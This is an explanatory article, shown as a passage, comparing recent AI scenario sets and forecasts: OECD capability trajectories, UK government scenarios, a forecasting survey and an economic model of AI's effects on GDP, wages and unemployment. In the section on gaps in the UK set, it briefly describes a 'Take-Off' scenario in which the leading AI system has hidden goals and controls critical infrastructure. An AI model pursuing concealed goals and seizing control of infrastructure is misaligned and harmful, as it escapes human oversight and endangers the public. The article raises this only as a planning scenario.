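# AI scenarios: whether they explore or predict, and how their baselines are chosen

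## What is an AI scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

An AI scenario is an internally consistent account of one way artificial intelligence could develop, and usually of what would follow for the economy or society, given stated assumptions. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. Governments, economists and forecasting groups publish both, sometimes under the same name, because opinions about AI's effects vary so much. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, point out that published estimates of AI's future impact on productivity differ by orders of magnitude. Unlike a forecaster, a scenario writer can use a set of scenarios to cover the whole range without saying which part of it is likely.

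Five publications from 2025 and 2026 show how differently people go about this:

- *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a single dated narrative of very fast AI progress.
- Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a February working paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, describe four paths for AI capability, from a standstill to acceleration.
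- Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March survey from the Forecasting Research Institute and academic partners, asked economists and four other groups for numbers.
- British policymakers received five scenarios in June with the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).
- The September paper by Korinek and colleagues, from the Anthropic Institute, an arm of the AI developer Anthropic, is a model of the American economy with three settings: modest, substantial and extreme change.

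### One example in four forms

Estimates of how long a software task AI will be able to handle by 2030 usually use the time horizon, a measure from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A twelve-hour horizon means a task that would take a skilled person twelve hours, however long the AI takes. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Hobbs and colleagues give GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, a horizon of 217 minutes at 50% but only 26 minutes at 80%. The Government Office for Science adds that the measure suits structured work with checkable results and does not directly capture performance on messier tasks.

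A projection is a calculation of where a quantity goes if a stated rule holds. Hobbs and colleagues start from a horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. Their evidence stops in October 2025, which leaves 56 months, or eight doublings, until mid-2030:

137 minutes × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes ≈ 24 days

That matches the 24 days they print. They equate a month with 43,830 minutes, so their days have 24 hours, and the task would fill more than three months of forty-hour weeks. Their accompanying narrative, however, describes work that takes a person roughly one month. The same calculation gives about 39 days if it starts from GPT-5's 217 minutes instead of 137.

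Hobbs and colleagues build a scenario around this number. In "Progress Continues", the AI systems of 2030 work with high autonomy within limits that people set. They learn on the job to some extent, through regular retraining, but still do worse in physical and complex social settings than in digital ones. Hobbs and colleagues also explain how the world could get there, for instance through continued growth in the computing power used for training. They present the scenario as coherent but don't claim that it will happen.

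A forecaster would make that further claim, for example by giving a 30% chance (the numbers here are invented) that some AI system will reach a 24-day horizon by mid-2030. If she also gives a 50% chance if training compute keeps growing at its present pace, and 10% if it doesn't, she has made two conditional forecasts, which are claims about what will happen if a stated condition holds. Her three numbers have to be consistent with one another. They are if she thinks compute is as likely as not to keep growing at that pace, because 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%.

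Projections and conditional forecasts are easy to confuse because both contain an "if". A projection's conclusion follows from its premise by arithmetic, whereas a conditional forecast is a judgement about how the world would respond, and can be wrong even when the condition comes true. The OECD projection, which uses the seven-month rule, implies a horizon of about three and a half hours in February 2026. The Government Office for Science puts the horizon at 12 hours by then, though the two figures come from different rounds of measurement. Anyone who had confidently forecast the OECD curve would have been badly wrong within months. As a projection, the curve is still arithmetically correct, though its premise seems to have failed.

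The survey by Karger and colleagues includes both unconditional and conditional forecasts. All things considered, the median respondent in each group expects US GDP to grow 2.5% a year. Economists forecast 3.5% growth if AI progress by 2030 is "rapid", with systems surpassing humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Reporting the 3.5% figure without that condition would make it a much stronger claim.

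Forecasts are also more useful to decision-makers when they are conditional. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction. They say that an official who is told only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given action would change the odds. They recommend asking how AI timelines would shift under different investments or diplomatic choices.

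### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

Some specialists do not keep "scenario" and "forecast" separate. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006), whose typology is now a standard reference, calls the concept of a scenario contested and deliberately uses it broadly enough to cover predictions. It sorts scenarios by the question a user wants answered. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, exploratory scenarios address what can happen, and normative scenarios address how to reach a particular target. The online guide *scenario methods* lists the two types in each class.

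Predictive scenarios include plain forecasts and "what-if" scenarios, which trace the consequences of a specified event. Karger and colleagues' unconditional and conditional questions closely match these two types. Exploratory scenarios are external if they vary forces outside the user's control and strategic if they vary the user's own choices. The Government Office for Science wrote external scenarios that left out any intervention by the British government, so that departments could try their own policies against each future. When a department does this, it is working on strategic scenarios.

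Normative scenarios start from a goal and describe how to reach it, either by adjusting the present system (preserving scenarios) or by changing its structure (transforming scenarios). A normative AI scenario might start with full employment in 2035 alongside very capable machines, and work backwards to the tax and training policies that could produce it. None of the five publications is mainly normative.

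Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge that early scenario developers such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who wrote *The Year 2000*, would have refused to call a prediction a scenario. In the 1950s Kahn worked at RAND, then a research institute for the American military, where he wrote step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. Nuclear powers had never fought one another, so planners had no past cases from which to calculate the odds. Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought the practice into business. In the early 1970s, before the crisis of October 1973 sharply raised oil prices, they gave Shell's managers contrasting accounts of the oil market, including one with such a rise. Wack mainly wanted to change the assumptions behind the managers' decisions.

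The UK Government Office for Science presents its scenarios for the same purpose, to expose blind spots under deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or even the range of outcomes. Sarma and colleagues at RAND now suggest using forecasts of advanced AI in this way too. They advise preparing for its early arrival as defence planners prepare for other plausible and consequential contingencies, without first settling how probable it is. On that view, a forecast can serve as a scenario, provided planners do not rely on its exact odds.

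### Capability, diffusion and AGI

Scenarios also differ in what they describe. Capability is what the best AI systems can do. Diffusion is how widely people and firms use a capability, and it can lag by decades. Karger and colleagues told survey respondents that their slow, moderate and rapid scenarios concerned capability alone, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating new systems might delay real use. However, a capability counted as achieved only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as humans. Korinek and colleagues enter diffusion into their model as a separate input, alongside the share of tasks that AI affects and the gain on each task. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, but acknowledges that high capability and low adoption could coexist.

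Even a plain label like "slow" means different things in different scenario sets. In the survey's slow scenario, AI in 2030 handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the OECD's lowest scenario, AI stays roughly where it was in 2025. In the British set, the lowest capability score still means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition. Hobbs and colleagues use a stricter one, which requires human-level scores on all nine of the OECD's capability indicators, including physical manipulation and robotics. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform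 humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment, was 2116.

### Four meanings of "baseline"

A baseline ordinarily means the trajectory against which an analyst compares the others. The word, or the idea, has four uses in AI scenarios.

For economists it is often a world without AI. Korinek and colleagues measure every result as a gap from such an economy. For output Y in year t,

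Δ ln Yₜ = ln Yₜ(with AI) − ln Yₜ(without AI)

Relative to the no-AI path, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher under modest change, 8.3% higher under substantial change and 32% higher under extreme change. Each figure compares the level of GDP in two imaginary economies in the same year. The 8.3% is therefore not growth between now and 2030, although the paper's abstract, which describes GDP as rising by 8%, is easy to read that way. Likewise, the wage for cognitive work in the extreme case is 11.5% below its no-AI path, not 11.5% below today's wage.

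A baseline can also be the continuation of a trend. The Government Office for Science groups its scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off relative to current trends, so its baseline is the current rate of improvement. A future in which AI keeps improving at that rate would match this baseline but could be far above a baseline without AI.

Official forecasters use "baseline" for their central or most likely case. Karger and colleagues compare their respondents' forecast of 2.5% growth with baseline forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters, typically 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. The difference of half a percentage point or more doesn't isolate AI's contribution, because the baselines may already allow for some AI and the respondents were also weighing every other influence on the economy.

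In the fourth use, the baseline is a whole set of scenarios, rather than any one of them, that gives planners a common starting point. The Government Office for Science hopes that its five scenarios together will serve as a "shared baseline" for planning across government, and Hobbs and colleagues describe their range of four trajectories as a baseline for policymakers. With a shared set, a transport ministry and a finance ministry can test their plans against the same futures.

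### From exploration to probability

The Government Office for Science uses scenarios purely to explore. It does not estimate how likely they are, and it says the real future will mix elements of several scenarios.

In their OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues also decline to assign probabilities, but they report that the AI performance their consulted experts expected for 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues". This hints at the scenarios' relative likelihood, but the evidence comes from nine interviewees who had little confidence in their own predictions.

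Korinek and colleagues don't attach probabilities to their scenarios either, although they calculate the consequences to decimal places. Readers can enter their own assumptions into Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online version of the model, and see the economy that results. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the median answers, run through the model, gave a result near the substantial-change scenario. The survey measures what the public expects, not how likely each of the three scenarios is.

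*AI 2027* is written as a story, and Korinek and colleagues class it among narrative accounts. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors offered its main storyline as their best guess at how events might go. That makes it a forecast with an implied probability, though the story by itself does not give odds for a set of alternatives.

Karger and colleagues take a fully probabilistic approach. They asked each respondent for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress. The average economist gave 61.4% to moderate and rapid progress combined, leaving 38.6% for slow progress. These probabilities can sum to 100% only if exactly one of the three scenarios occurs. Because AI may well advance quickly in software and slowly in robotics, they asked respondents to pick whichever scenario fitted best on balance.

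## How do governments build a set of AI scenarios?

The British government and the OECD both published exploratory scenario sets for 2030 in the first half of 2026. British officials picked several uncertain questions, such as how safe AI will be and how far countries will cooperate, and combined different answers into contrasting worlds. At the OECD, Hobbs and colleagues mainly varied how fast AI improves and described what systems could do in 2030 at each speed. The British set is more useful to planners who want to know how the same technology could turn out well or badly, while the OECD set suits those who want to know how capable the technology might become.

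### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

The British method dates from 2023, when officials needed scenarios quickly for that November's AI Safety Summit. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes it in full. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government took part in the workshops and reviews.

The team first looked for critical uncertainties, factors that are both highly important and highly uncertain. It found 27 candidates and grouped them under five headings: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. The safety heading covered whether people can control AI systems, whether anyone can interpret their inner workings, how they behave in new settings, whose values they reflect and whether they run critical infrastructure.

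The team included the developments that seemed more certain in the background of every scenario. It assumed that the leading models would keep improving for a few years and that a handful of companies would stay at or near the front. A scenario set is most vulnerable to errors in these shared assumptions, because one mistake affects every scenario.

The team then wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 for each critical uncertainty. In the low outcome for capability, AI systems improve gradually, respond only to requests, work under human oversight and do not improve themselves. In the high outcome, an early form of AGI acts without human input, even in the physical world, and can set its own goals. The Government Office for Science concedes that such either-or choices are "unrealistically binary", but it used them to reach a manageable number of scenarios and restored the detail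 afterwards.

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

possible worlds. Some of these don't hang together, and the team removed them with the help of morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many interacting variables and no equation to link them. The analyst lists the possible states of each variable, checks each state against every state of the other variables, and strikes out any world that contains an implausible pair.

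With five two-way uncertainties, this means 40 checks, because there are ten pairs of uncertainties and each pair has four combinations of outcomes. In a hypothetical example, deciding that open access to AI ruled out a high level of safety would remove eight worlds, since the other three uncertainties could still turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 ways. As few as four rejections can reduce 32 worlds to 13, the number that remained in the British exercise, so a handful of judgements about which outcomes are compatible may have removed more than half of the possibilities.

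Experts voted on the 13 remaining scenarios to help the team choose five. In "AI Disappoints", progress was slower than many people expected. In "AI 'Wild West'", many actors, including authoritarian states, had many moderately capable systems. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", technology companies controlled capable but narrow systems that automated jobs. The other two scenarios had very advanced AI. In one, it was openly available and unpredictable. In the other, a few firms controlled it, and it was too general for anyone to evaluate fully. Finally, the team wrote a narrative for each scenario, with a chain of events that could lead to it by 2030.

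### The 2026 revision

For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science kept the method and many of the themes but rewrote the evidence and every narrative. It made labour displacement a sixth critical uncertainty. Labour displacement had previously come under the level of use, which mixed up how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. The office also renamed some headings, changing "safety" to "security" and "level and distribution of use" to "adoption".

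Officials score each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. On capability they use only three of the five scores. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", in which progress slows, both get 1. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", in which it continues, get 3, and "Take-Off" gets 5. Because two scenarios share the middle trajectory, a reader can see how much depends on everything other than capability:

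| Critical uncertainty | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 | 3 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 1 |
| Security | 5 | 4 |
| Adoption | 4 | 5 |
| Labour displacement | 2 | 4 |
| Global cooperation | 5 | 1 |

A high distribution score means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that access is cheap and widespread. A high displacement score means that AI mostly replaces workers instead of assisting them.

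In both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can automate most of what a remote worker does, so a set with one scenario for each level of capability could include only one of them. In "Augmented Growth", several American companies make the leading systems. Legal and social constraints and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and overall unemployment stays stable. In "Transformation Economy", two American companies hold nearly the whole market, firms hand entire projects to AI, and British unemployment reaches recession levels. Only half of the workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones.

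The scores are rough labels, and officials did not always apply them consistently. "Augmented Growth" has a 5 for cooperation in its heading but about 4 in the description of its chart. "Slow Burn" has a 3 for distribution in its heading but a 2 in an annex. The narratives are more informative, as are the historical comparisons officials use for the pace of adoption. In "Slow Burn", AI spreads about as fast as electricity did in the early twentieth century. In "Open Frontier", it spreads about as fast as the internet did, and in "Augmented Growth", about as fast as smartphones did. In the other two scenarios, it spreads faster than any earlier technology.

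### The OECD's four speeds

Hobbs and colleagues combined a literature review, nine expert interviews and standard foresight techniques, and used trend extrapolation to make the results more concrete. They asked the interviewees what peak performance they expected from AI by 2030, what it would still be unable to do, how much human help it would need and what evidence there was for and against their views. An OECD expert group then reviewed the draft scenarios.

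Much of the literature review covers reasons progress might stop or speed up. The computing power used to train leading models had more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and published estimates suggested that this growth could continue until about 2030, when electricity supply might begin to limit it. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms had also halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, but nobody knew whether researchers had already found the easiest improvements.

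The evidence on whether AI was speeding up its own development was contradictory. In randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, coding assistants helped developers complete tasks at a 26% higher rate. In another trial, experienced developers working in their own areas of expertise became about 20% slower with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Making developers faster is one of the main routes to acceleration, so acceleration is more plausible if the first result holds for AI research than if the second does.

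The authors sorted the possibilities into four classes and gave each a historical analogue:

- In "Progress Stalls", existing methods reach fundamental limits soon after 2025 and nothing replaces them. The speed of passenger aircraft followed this course when it levelled off at around 500 knots after 1960.
- In "Progress Slows", developers have used up the easier improvements, as happened with antibiotics after the 1960s.
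- In "Progress Continues", growth carries on at its recent pace, as it did for five decades with computer chips.
- In "Progress Accelerates", new breakthroughs and help from AI itself make progress faster, much as new techniques did for the cost of DNA sequencing.

The analogues show that technologies have followed all four courses, but they give no reason to expect any particular one for AI. The paper instead lists specific arguments for and against the plausibility of each class.

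They also score each class on the OECD's AI capability indicators, nine five-point scales on which 5 means roughly human-level performance. The starting scores describe the best systems of late 2024, and in the stall they are still the same in 2030. (Metacognition, in the table, is the ability to monitor one's own reasoning.)

| Indicator | Late 2024 and Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
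|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The indicators are scored in whole levels, so smaller gains don't show. In "Progress Slows", AI improves by less than one level on five of the nine indicators, and its scores on those five are the same as in a complete stall.

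In the four main scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates, with language staying ahead of robotics, for instance. They relax that assumption in eight variants, two for each scenario. "Forgetful AI" is a version of "Progress Continues" in which memory lags behind and holds back social interaction and problem solving. In "Simple Robots", physical abilities catch up a little although progress slows overall. Both variants of the fastest scenario have more capable AI than the scenario itself. One is AGI in the OECD's strict sense, and in the other AI exceeds human level on every indicator except the two physical ones.

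A short chapter on plausibility concludes that the evidence is not strong enough to discount any of these futures, and that the set doesn't cover every possibility. The experts disagreed widely. Some thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, some thought a stall was plausible, and others doubted that AI would match human abilities even within decades.

"Not strong enough to discount" is a lenient test, and some scenarios pass it more easily than others. The authors themselves argue that some useful algorithmic innovation is likely by 2030, and that further scaling would probably bring at least small gains. Those are fairly strong objections to the stall scenario, in which capabilities barely change for almost five years. It stays in the set because nobody could rule it out, which is a good enough reason when the purpose is to explore.

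### Where the floor and the ceiling come from

Both teams had to choose their slowest and fastest cases, and their slowest cases are very different. In the OECD's, AI plateaus at about its October 2025 level. In the lowest British scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in areas where a computer can check the answer. The British range therefore excludes a plateau at the 2026 level.

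AI has already exceeded the time horizon that the OECD's lowest scenario, the stall, gives for 2030. In that scenario, Hobbs and colleagues assume that the time horizon doubles once more and then stops growing, which leaves it at about four hours for software tasks. The Government Office for Science reports a time horizon of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out.

The comparison is limited because the measurements differ and because both figures concern software, where progress has been unusually fast. They don't show that AI has passed the level in "Progress Stalls" in social interaction or robotics. Progress could still stop tomorrow, but a stall that began now would leave software abilities well above those in "Progress Stalls" and below those in "Progress Slows", where the horizon reaches two full days. Planners who want to include a stall in the set should start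 it from the present.

The first British set had the same problem. The lowest AI capability that officials thought plausible for 2030 was a system that responded to requests under human oversight. By June 2026, less than three years later, they were describing systems that had already passed that level and could plan and carry out long tasks with little human intervention.

Experience of this kind may explain why the new British scenarios set such a high minimum for AI capability. Officials now consider AI unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", and argue that even if progress slowed sharply, developers would find new ways to build existing models into products. That is a good argument that AI will become more useful, but a weaker one that the underlying systems will become substantially more capable, which is what a capability score of 1 is supposed to mean. Although neither team attaches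 probabilities to its scenarios, leaving out a plateau means judging it too unlikely to plan for.

The two sets are much more alike in their most advanced scenarios. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. In "Progress Accelerates", it reaches or passes human level in all cognitive abilities and lags only in physical ones. The sets are not independent, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The British scenario describes what robots can do in almost the same words as the OECD, and the Government Office for Science lists Hobbs among the outside experts who advised on its report or reviewed it.

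The scales behind these limits also work differently. The OECD's indicators measure AI against human ability, so a 3 in one edition should mean the same as a 3 in the next. But the scale stops at human level, so the OECD can only record anything beyond that as ">5". A British score marks a position within the range that officials find plausible for 2030, which they redraw with each edition. "AI 'Wild West'" had a capability score of 3 in the first set, and its successor, "Open Frontier", has a 1. The score fell because officials moved the scenario from continued progress to a slowdown and because the low end of the scale had risen, so it doesn't mean that they now expect weaker AI in such a world. Anyone comparing the two editions has to rely on the descriptions rather than the scores.

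### What the expert vote selects for

The experts voted on the 13 British candidates to help find a set that was "sufficiently diverse and interesting". The stated criteria did not include likelihood. The team also wanted scenarios that would stretch policymakers and depart from what they regarded as business as usual. This is sensible for a stress test, since a department learns little from testing its plans against five similar scenarios. But the set may leave out the future most people expect.

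The number of scenarios of a given kind does not show how likely that kind is. Two of the five scenarios from 2023 had the highest possible score for capability. Someone who treated all five as equally likely would have put the chance of very advanced AI by 2030 at 40%, although no expert had given any such figure. Officials merged those two scenarios into one in the 2026 set, so the same reasoning would give 20%.

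A small selection can also create patterns that nobody intended. The Government Office for Science treated openness as a trade-off, in which more people can misuse a powerful model but more people can also find its faults. But both of the 2023 scenarios with open access to AI had a safety score of 1 or 2, and all three with tightly controlled access had a 4 or 5, so readers could easily have concluded that open models are dangerous and closed ones safe. The newer set breaks this pattern with "Take-Off", where the American government and a few companies control access to the best systems and security has the lowest score.

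The OECD method avoids some of these problems because nobody had to choose four scenarios from a longer list. Its four speeds systematically cover slower, similar and faster progress. But the method is of little help with questions that are not mainly about speed. Hobbs and colleagues mention market concentration, geopolitics and public opinion as influences on how fast AI improves, without building separate scenarios around them.

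### Leaving out British policy

Both British sets leave out new action by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies. This makes the scenarios pessimistic. Most of the experts consulted in 2023 thought that governments would have to act to reduce the risks of AI, so scenarios without British action were bound to contain serious problems, and the team deliberately left out any that were largely benign. It also acknowledged that it was implausible that the government would take no new action until 2030. Every scenario therefore includes at least one assumption that the team believed to be false, which is acceptable in a policy test but would be a serious flaw in a forecast.

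The 2026 team added "Augmented Growth" partly to balance risks and opportunities better. It shows how hard it is to keep British policy out of the scenarios. AI is mostly secure in "Augmented Growth" because allies, including the Five Eyes countries, have agreed on international safety standards. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Unless the other four acted without it, the most favourable scenario already includes a British policy. If a department used that scenario to test the value of joining such an agreement, some of the benefit would already be included.

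Hobbs and colleagues treat government policy as one possible cause of their scenarios, since it might slow AI down or speed it up, deliberately or by accident. This is more realistic, but it makes the scenarios harder to use as a test, because a stall caused by regulation would call for a different response than one caused by technical limits.

### Why five stories leave gaps

Six uncertainties with five possible scores each allow 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and the British set contains five of them. This comparison exaggerates how much the set leaves out, because many combinations are incoherent and many others are nearly identical, but some of the missing ones matter.

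In the 2023 set, one of the two scenarios with the most advanced AI had a safety score of 4, and the other had open access. After the merger, only "Take-Off" has the highest capability score, and in it the leading AI system has hidden goals and controls critical infrastructure. A finance ministry studying how very advanced AI would affect tax revenue has no scenario in which such AI is well controlled, so it has to separate the economic effects from those of a security disaster. The new set also lacks the 2023 scenario that combined very advanced AI with low use, which is consistent with its assumption that capability and adoption are linked.

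A 2×2 is a simpler design that leaves no gaps of this kind, but only because it covers far less. *Four Futures for Jobs*, from the World Economic Forum, takes two critical uncertainties, gives each two outcomes and describes a scenario for each of the four combinations. This method requires no elimination or voting, and readers can remember the result. But the choice of uncertainties determines which contrasts the scenarios can show. If the British team had used capability and adoption, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" would have shared one of the four combinations, and the set would have lost the contrast between stable employment and mass unemployment.

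The two uncertainties should also be independent. If they tend to move together, two of the four boxes describe implausible worlds, which the authors still have to write up. Capability and adoption would probably fail this requirement as well. Morphological analysis removes the implausible combinations, but it requires many more judgements that readers can't easily check.

The Government Office for Science suggests two ways to partly fill the gaps in its own set of scenarios. A department can add shocks to a scenario by asking what would happen if a policy failed, a trend broke or something unexpected occurred, such as the large technology companies permanently losing their lead. It can also build new scenarios around one of the three capability trajectories, which officials describe separately in an annex. The finance ministry, for example, could combine the most advanced AI with effective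 control and work out the tax consequences.

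## How do assumptions about AI become figures for growth and jobs?

A finance ministry estimating tax revenue in a scenario needs figures for output, wages and employment, which a narrative describes only loosely. Experts also disagree most about how to derive these figures from assumptions about AI. Karger and colleagues found that expert forecasts differed mainly because experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress.

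Korinek and colleagues built their model of the American economy to make explicit how assumptions about AI become figures for growth and jobs. A user enters assumptions about AI in 2030, and the model calculates GDP, wages, unemployment and the division of income between workers and owners of capital. The three scenarios are exploratory. On the no-AI path, GDP grows by 2% a year.

### What goes into the model

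Korinek and colleagues treat each job as a bundle of tasks. In an example on Anthropic's web page, AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help a nurse draft discharge instructions, and it may take over ordering the ward's supplies. The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62% of American workers, and AI directly affects only the tasks in these jobs. It affects other workers indirectly, through demand for their work and competition from displaced workers. The division is crude. For example, it counts registered nurses as cognitive workers, although the same web page names nursing as a job that displaced coders might move into.

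Seven inputs differ between the scenarios:

- The share of tasks affected (m) is the part of all human work, weighted by what employers paid for it in 2024, that AI affects.
- Diffusion (d) is how often people actually use AI for those tasks. If AI can review contracts and firms use it for four reviews in ten, d is 0.4 for that task.
- The gain per task (a) is the natural logarithm of the increase in productivity each time AI does or helps with a task. A value of 0.45 means 57% higher productivity, because e^0.45 ≈ 1.57.
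- The automation share (ψ) is the fraction of AI use in which AI does the work outright. In the rest, a worker does it with AI's help.
- The new-task ratio (ρ) is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI automates.
- The search discount measures how effective a job search is outside a worker's own group of occupations. At 0.17, searching there is about a sixth as effective as searching at home.
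- The posting speed is the share of unfilled demand for workers that the growing occupations advertise each month.

| Input, 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected (m) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion (d) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain per task (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share (ψ) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New-task ratio (ρ) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
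| Search discount | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Posting speed | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Only the product of the first two inputs, m × d, affects the results. AI that applies to half of all tasks but handles a fifth of the cases has the same effect as AI that applies to a fifth of tasks and handles half of the cases. In the extreme scenario, m × d is 0.30, so AI performs 30% of all the work that people did before, or nearly half of all cognitive work.

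### Why the GDP gain differs from m × d × a

Multiplying the first three inputs gives the average productivity gain across all human work:

- modest: 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.012
- substantial: 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.054
- extreme: 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.24

The reported GDP gains over the no-AI path are larger, at 1.6%, 8.3% and 32%. That is odd at first sight, because labour accounts for only 60% of the economy's costs, and a gain on human work should therefore count for less in the economy as a whole. It does count for less in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital:

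Δ ln TFP ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

This gives 0.7%, 3.2% and 14%, close to the 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% in the full simulation. GDP rises by more than TFP because AI also leads firms to add capital, such as computing equipment. The paper's approximate equation for output per worker has four terms:

Δ ln(Y/L) ≈ mda + (1 − ρ)ψmd − (1 − σ)ψmda − σ(s_K/s_L) Δ ln r

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. The ratio of capital's share of income to labour's, s_K/s_L, is 0.4/0.6, and r is the cost of renting capital.

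The second term accounts for most of the difference. When AI takes over a task completely, the worker can do something else, so the economy has more inputs. This effect depends on how many tasks move to machines, and new tasks for people reduce it. The third term is negative because tasks complement one another. A firm gains little from drafting twice as many contracts if the people who negotiate them are no faster, so it doesn't expand the automated work in proportion to its lower cost. The last term is negative because greater demand for capital raises its price.

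Entering the scenario values gives:

| Term | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain, mda | 0.0120 | 0.0540 | 0.2400 |
| Tasks that move to capital | 0.0100 | 0.0675 | 0.2700 |
| Complementary tasks | −0.0030 | −0.0202 | −0.1080 |
| Dearer capital | −0.0026 | −0.0150 | −0.0561 |
| Sum | 0.0164 | 0.0863 | 0.3459 |
| Sum as a percentage gain | 1.7% | 9.0% | 41% |
| GDP gain that the paper reports | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

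The equation works well for the first two scenarios but gives too high a figure for the third. The paper's exact equations for an economy with full employment still give about 43% in the extreme case, so approximation error doesn't explain the overestimate. The remaining gap of roughly ten percentage points is output the economy loses because displaced workers are unemployed, or because too many people are still attached to occupations that need fewer of them.

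### Growth, income and unemployment

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
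| Wages in other occupations, against no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The 15.4% in the extreme scenario is the growth rate in the final year. From mid-2026 to the start of 2030, the economy grows by 40%, or about 10% a year on average. Even the substantial scenario ends with faster growth than in any year of the dot-com boom, when growth peaked at 4.7% in 1999.

Labour's share of income falls because the whole wage bill for an automated task goes to capital, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. In the extreme scenario, labour receives 45% of an economy 1.32 times as large as it would be without AI. The larger economy almost exactly offsets the smaller share (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), so workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, and almost all the gain goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about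 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income to what it would have been without AI.

Cognitive wages fall too slowly for firms to keep everyone on, so firms lay off workers, who then have to search for jobs in occupations where they have little experience. The amount of unemployment depends heavily on wage rigidity, which is the same in all three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap between the actual cognitive wage and the market-clearing wage closes each year, but acknowledge that economists have no agreed value for this rate.

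If wages adjusted at once, overall unemployment in the extreme scenario would be 3.1%, lower than without AI, but cognitive workers' wages would be 42% below their no-AI path. If only a tenth of the gap closed each year, unemployment would be 15.2% and cognitive workers' wages would be 2.8% above the no-AI path. The 11.9% unemployment figure is therefore much less certain than the general result that cognitive workers lose heavily, through lower pay, lost jobs or both.

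The supply of capital matters just as much. The paper assumes that a 1% rise in the cost of renting capital increases its supply by 3%. If supply increased by only 1%, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% above the no-AI path instead of 32%, and the average wage would be 9% below that path instead of 10% above it. So whether AI raises or lowers the average wage can depend on how quickly investors can build data centres.

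### Where the values come from

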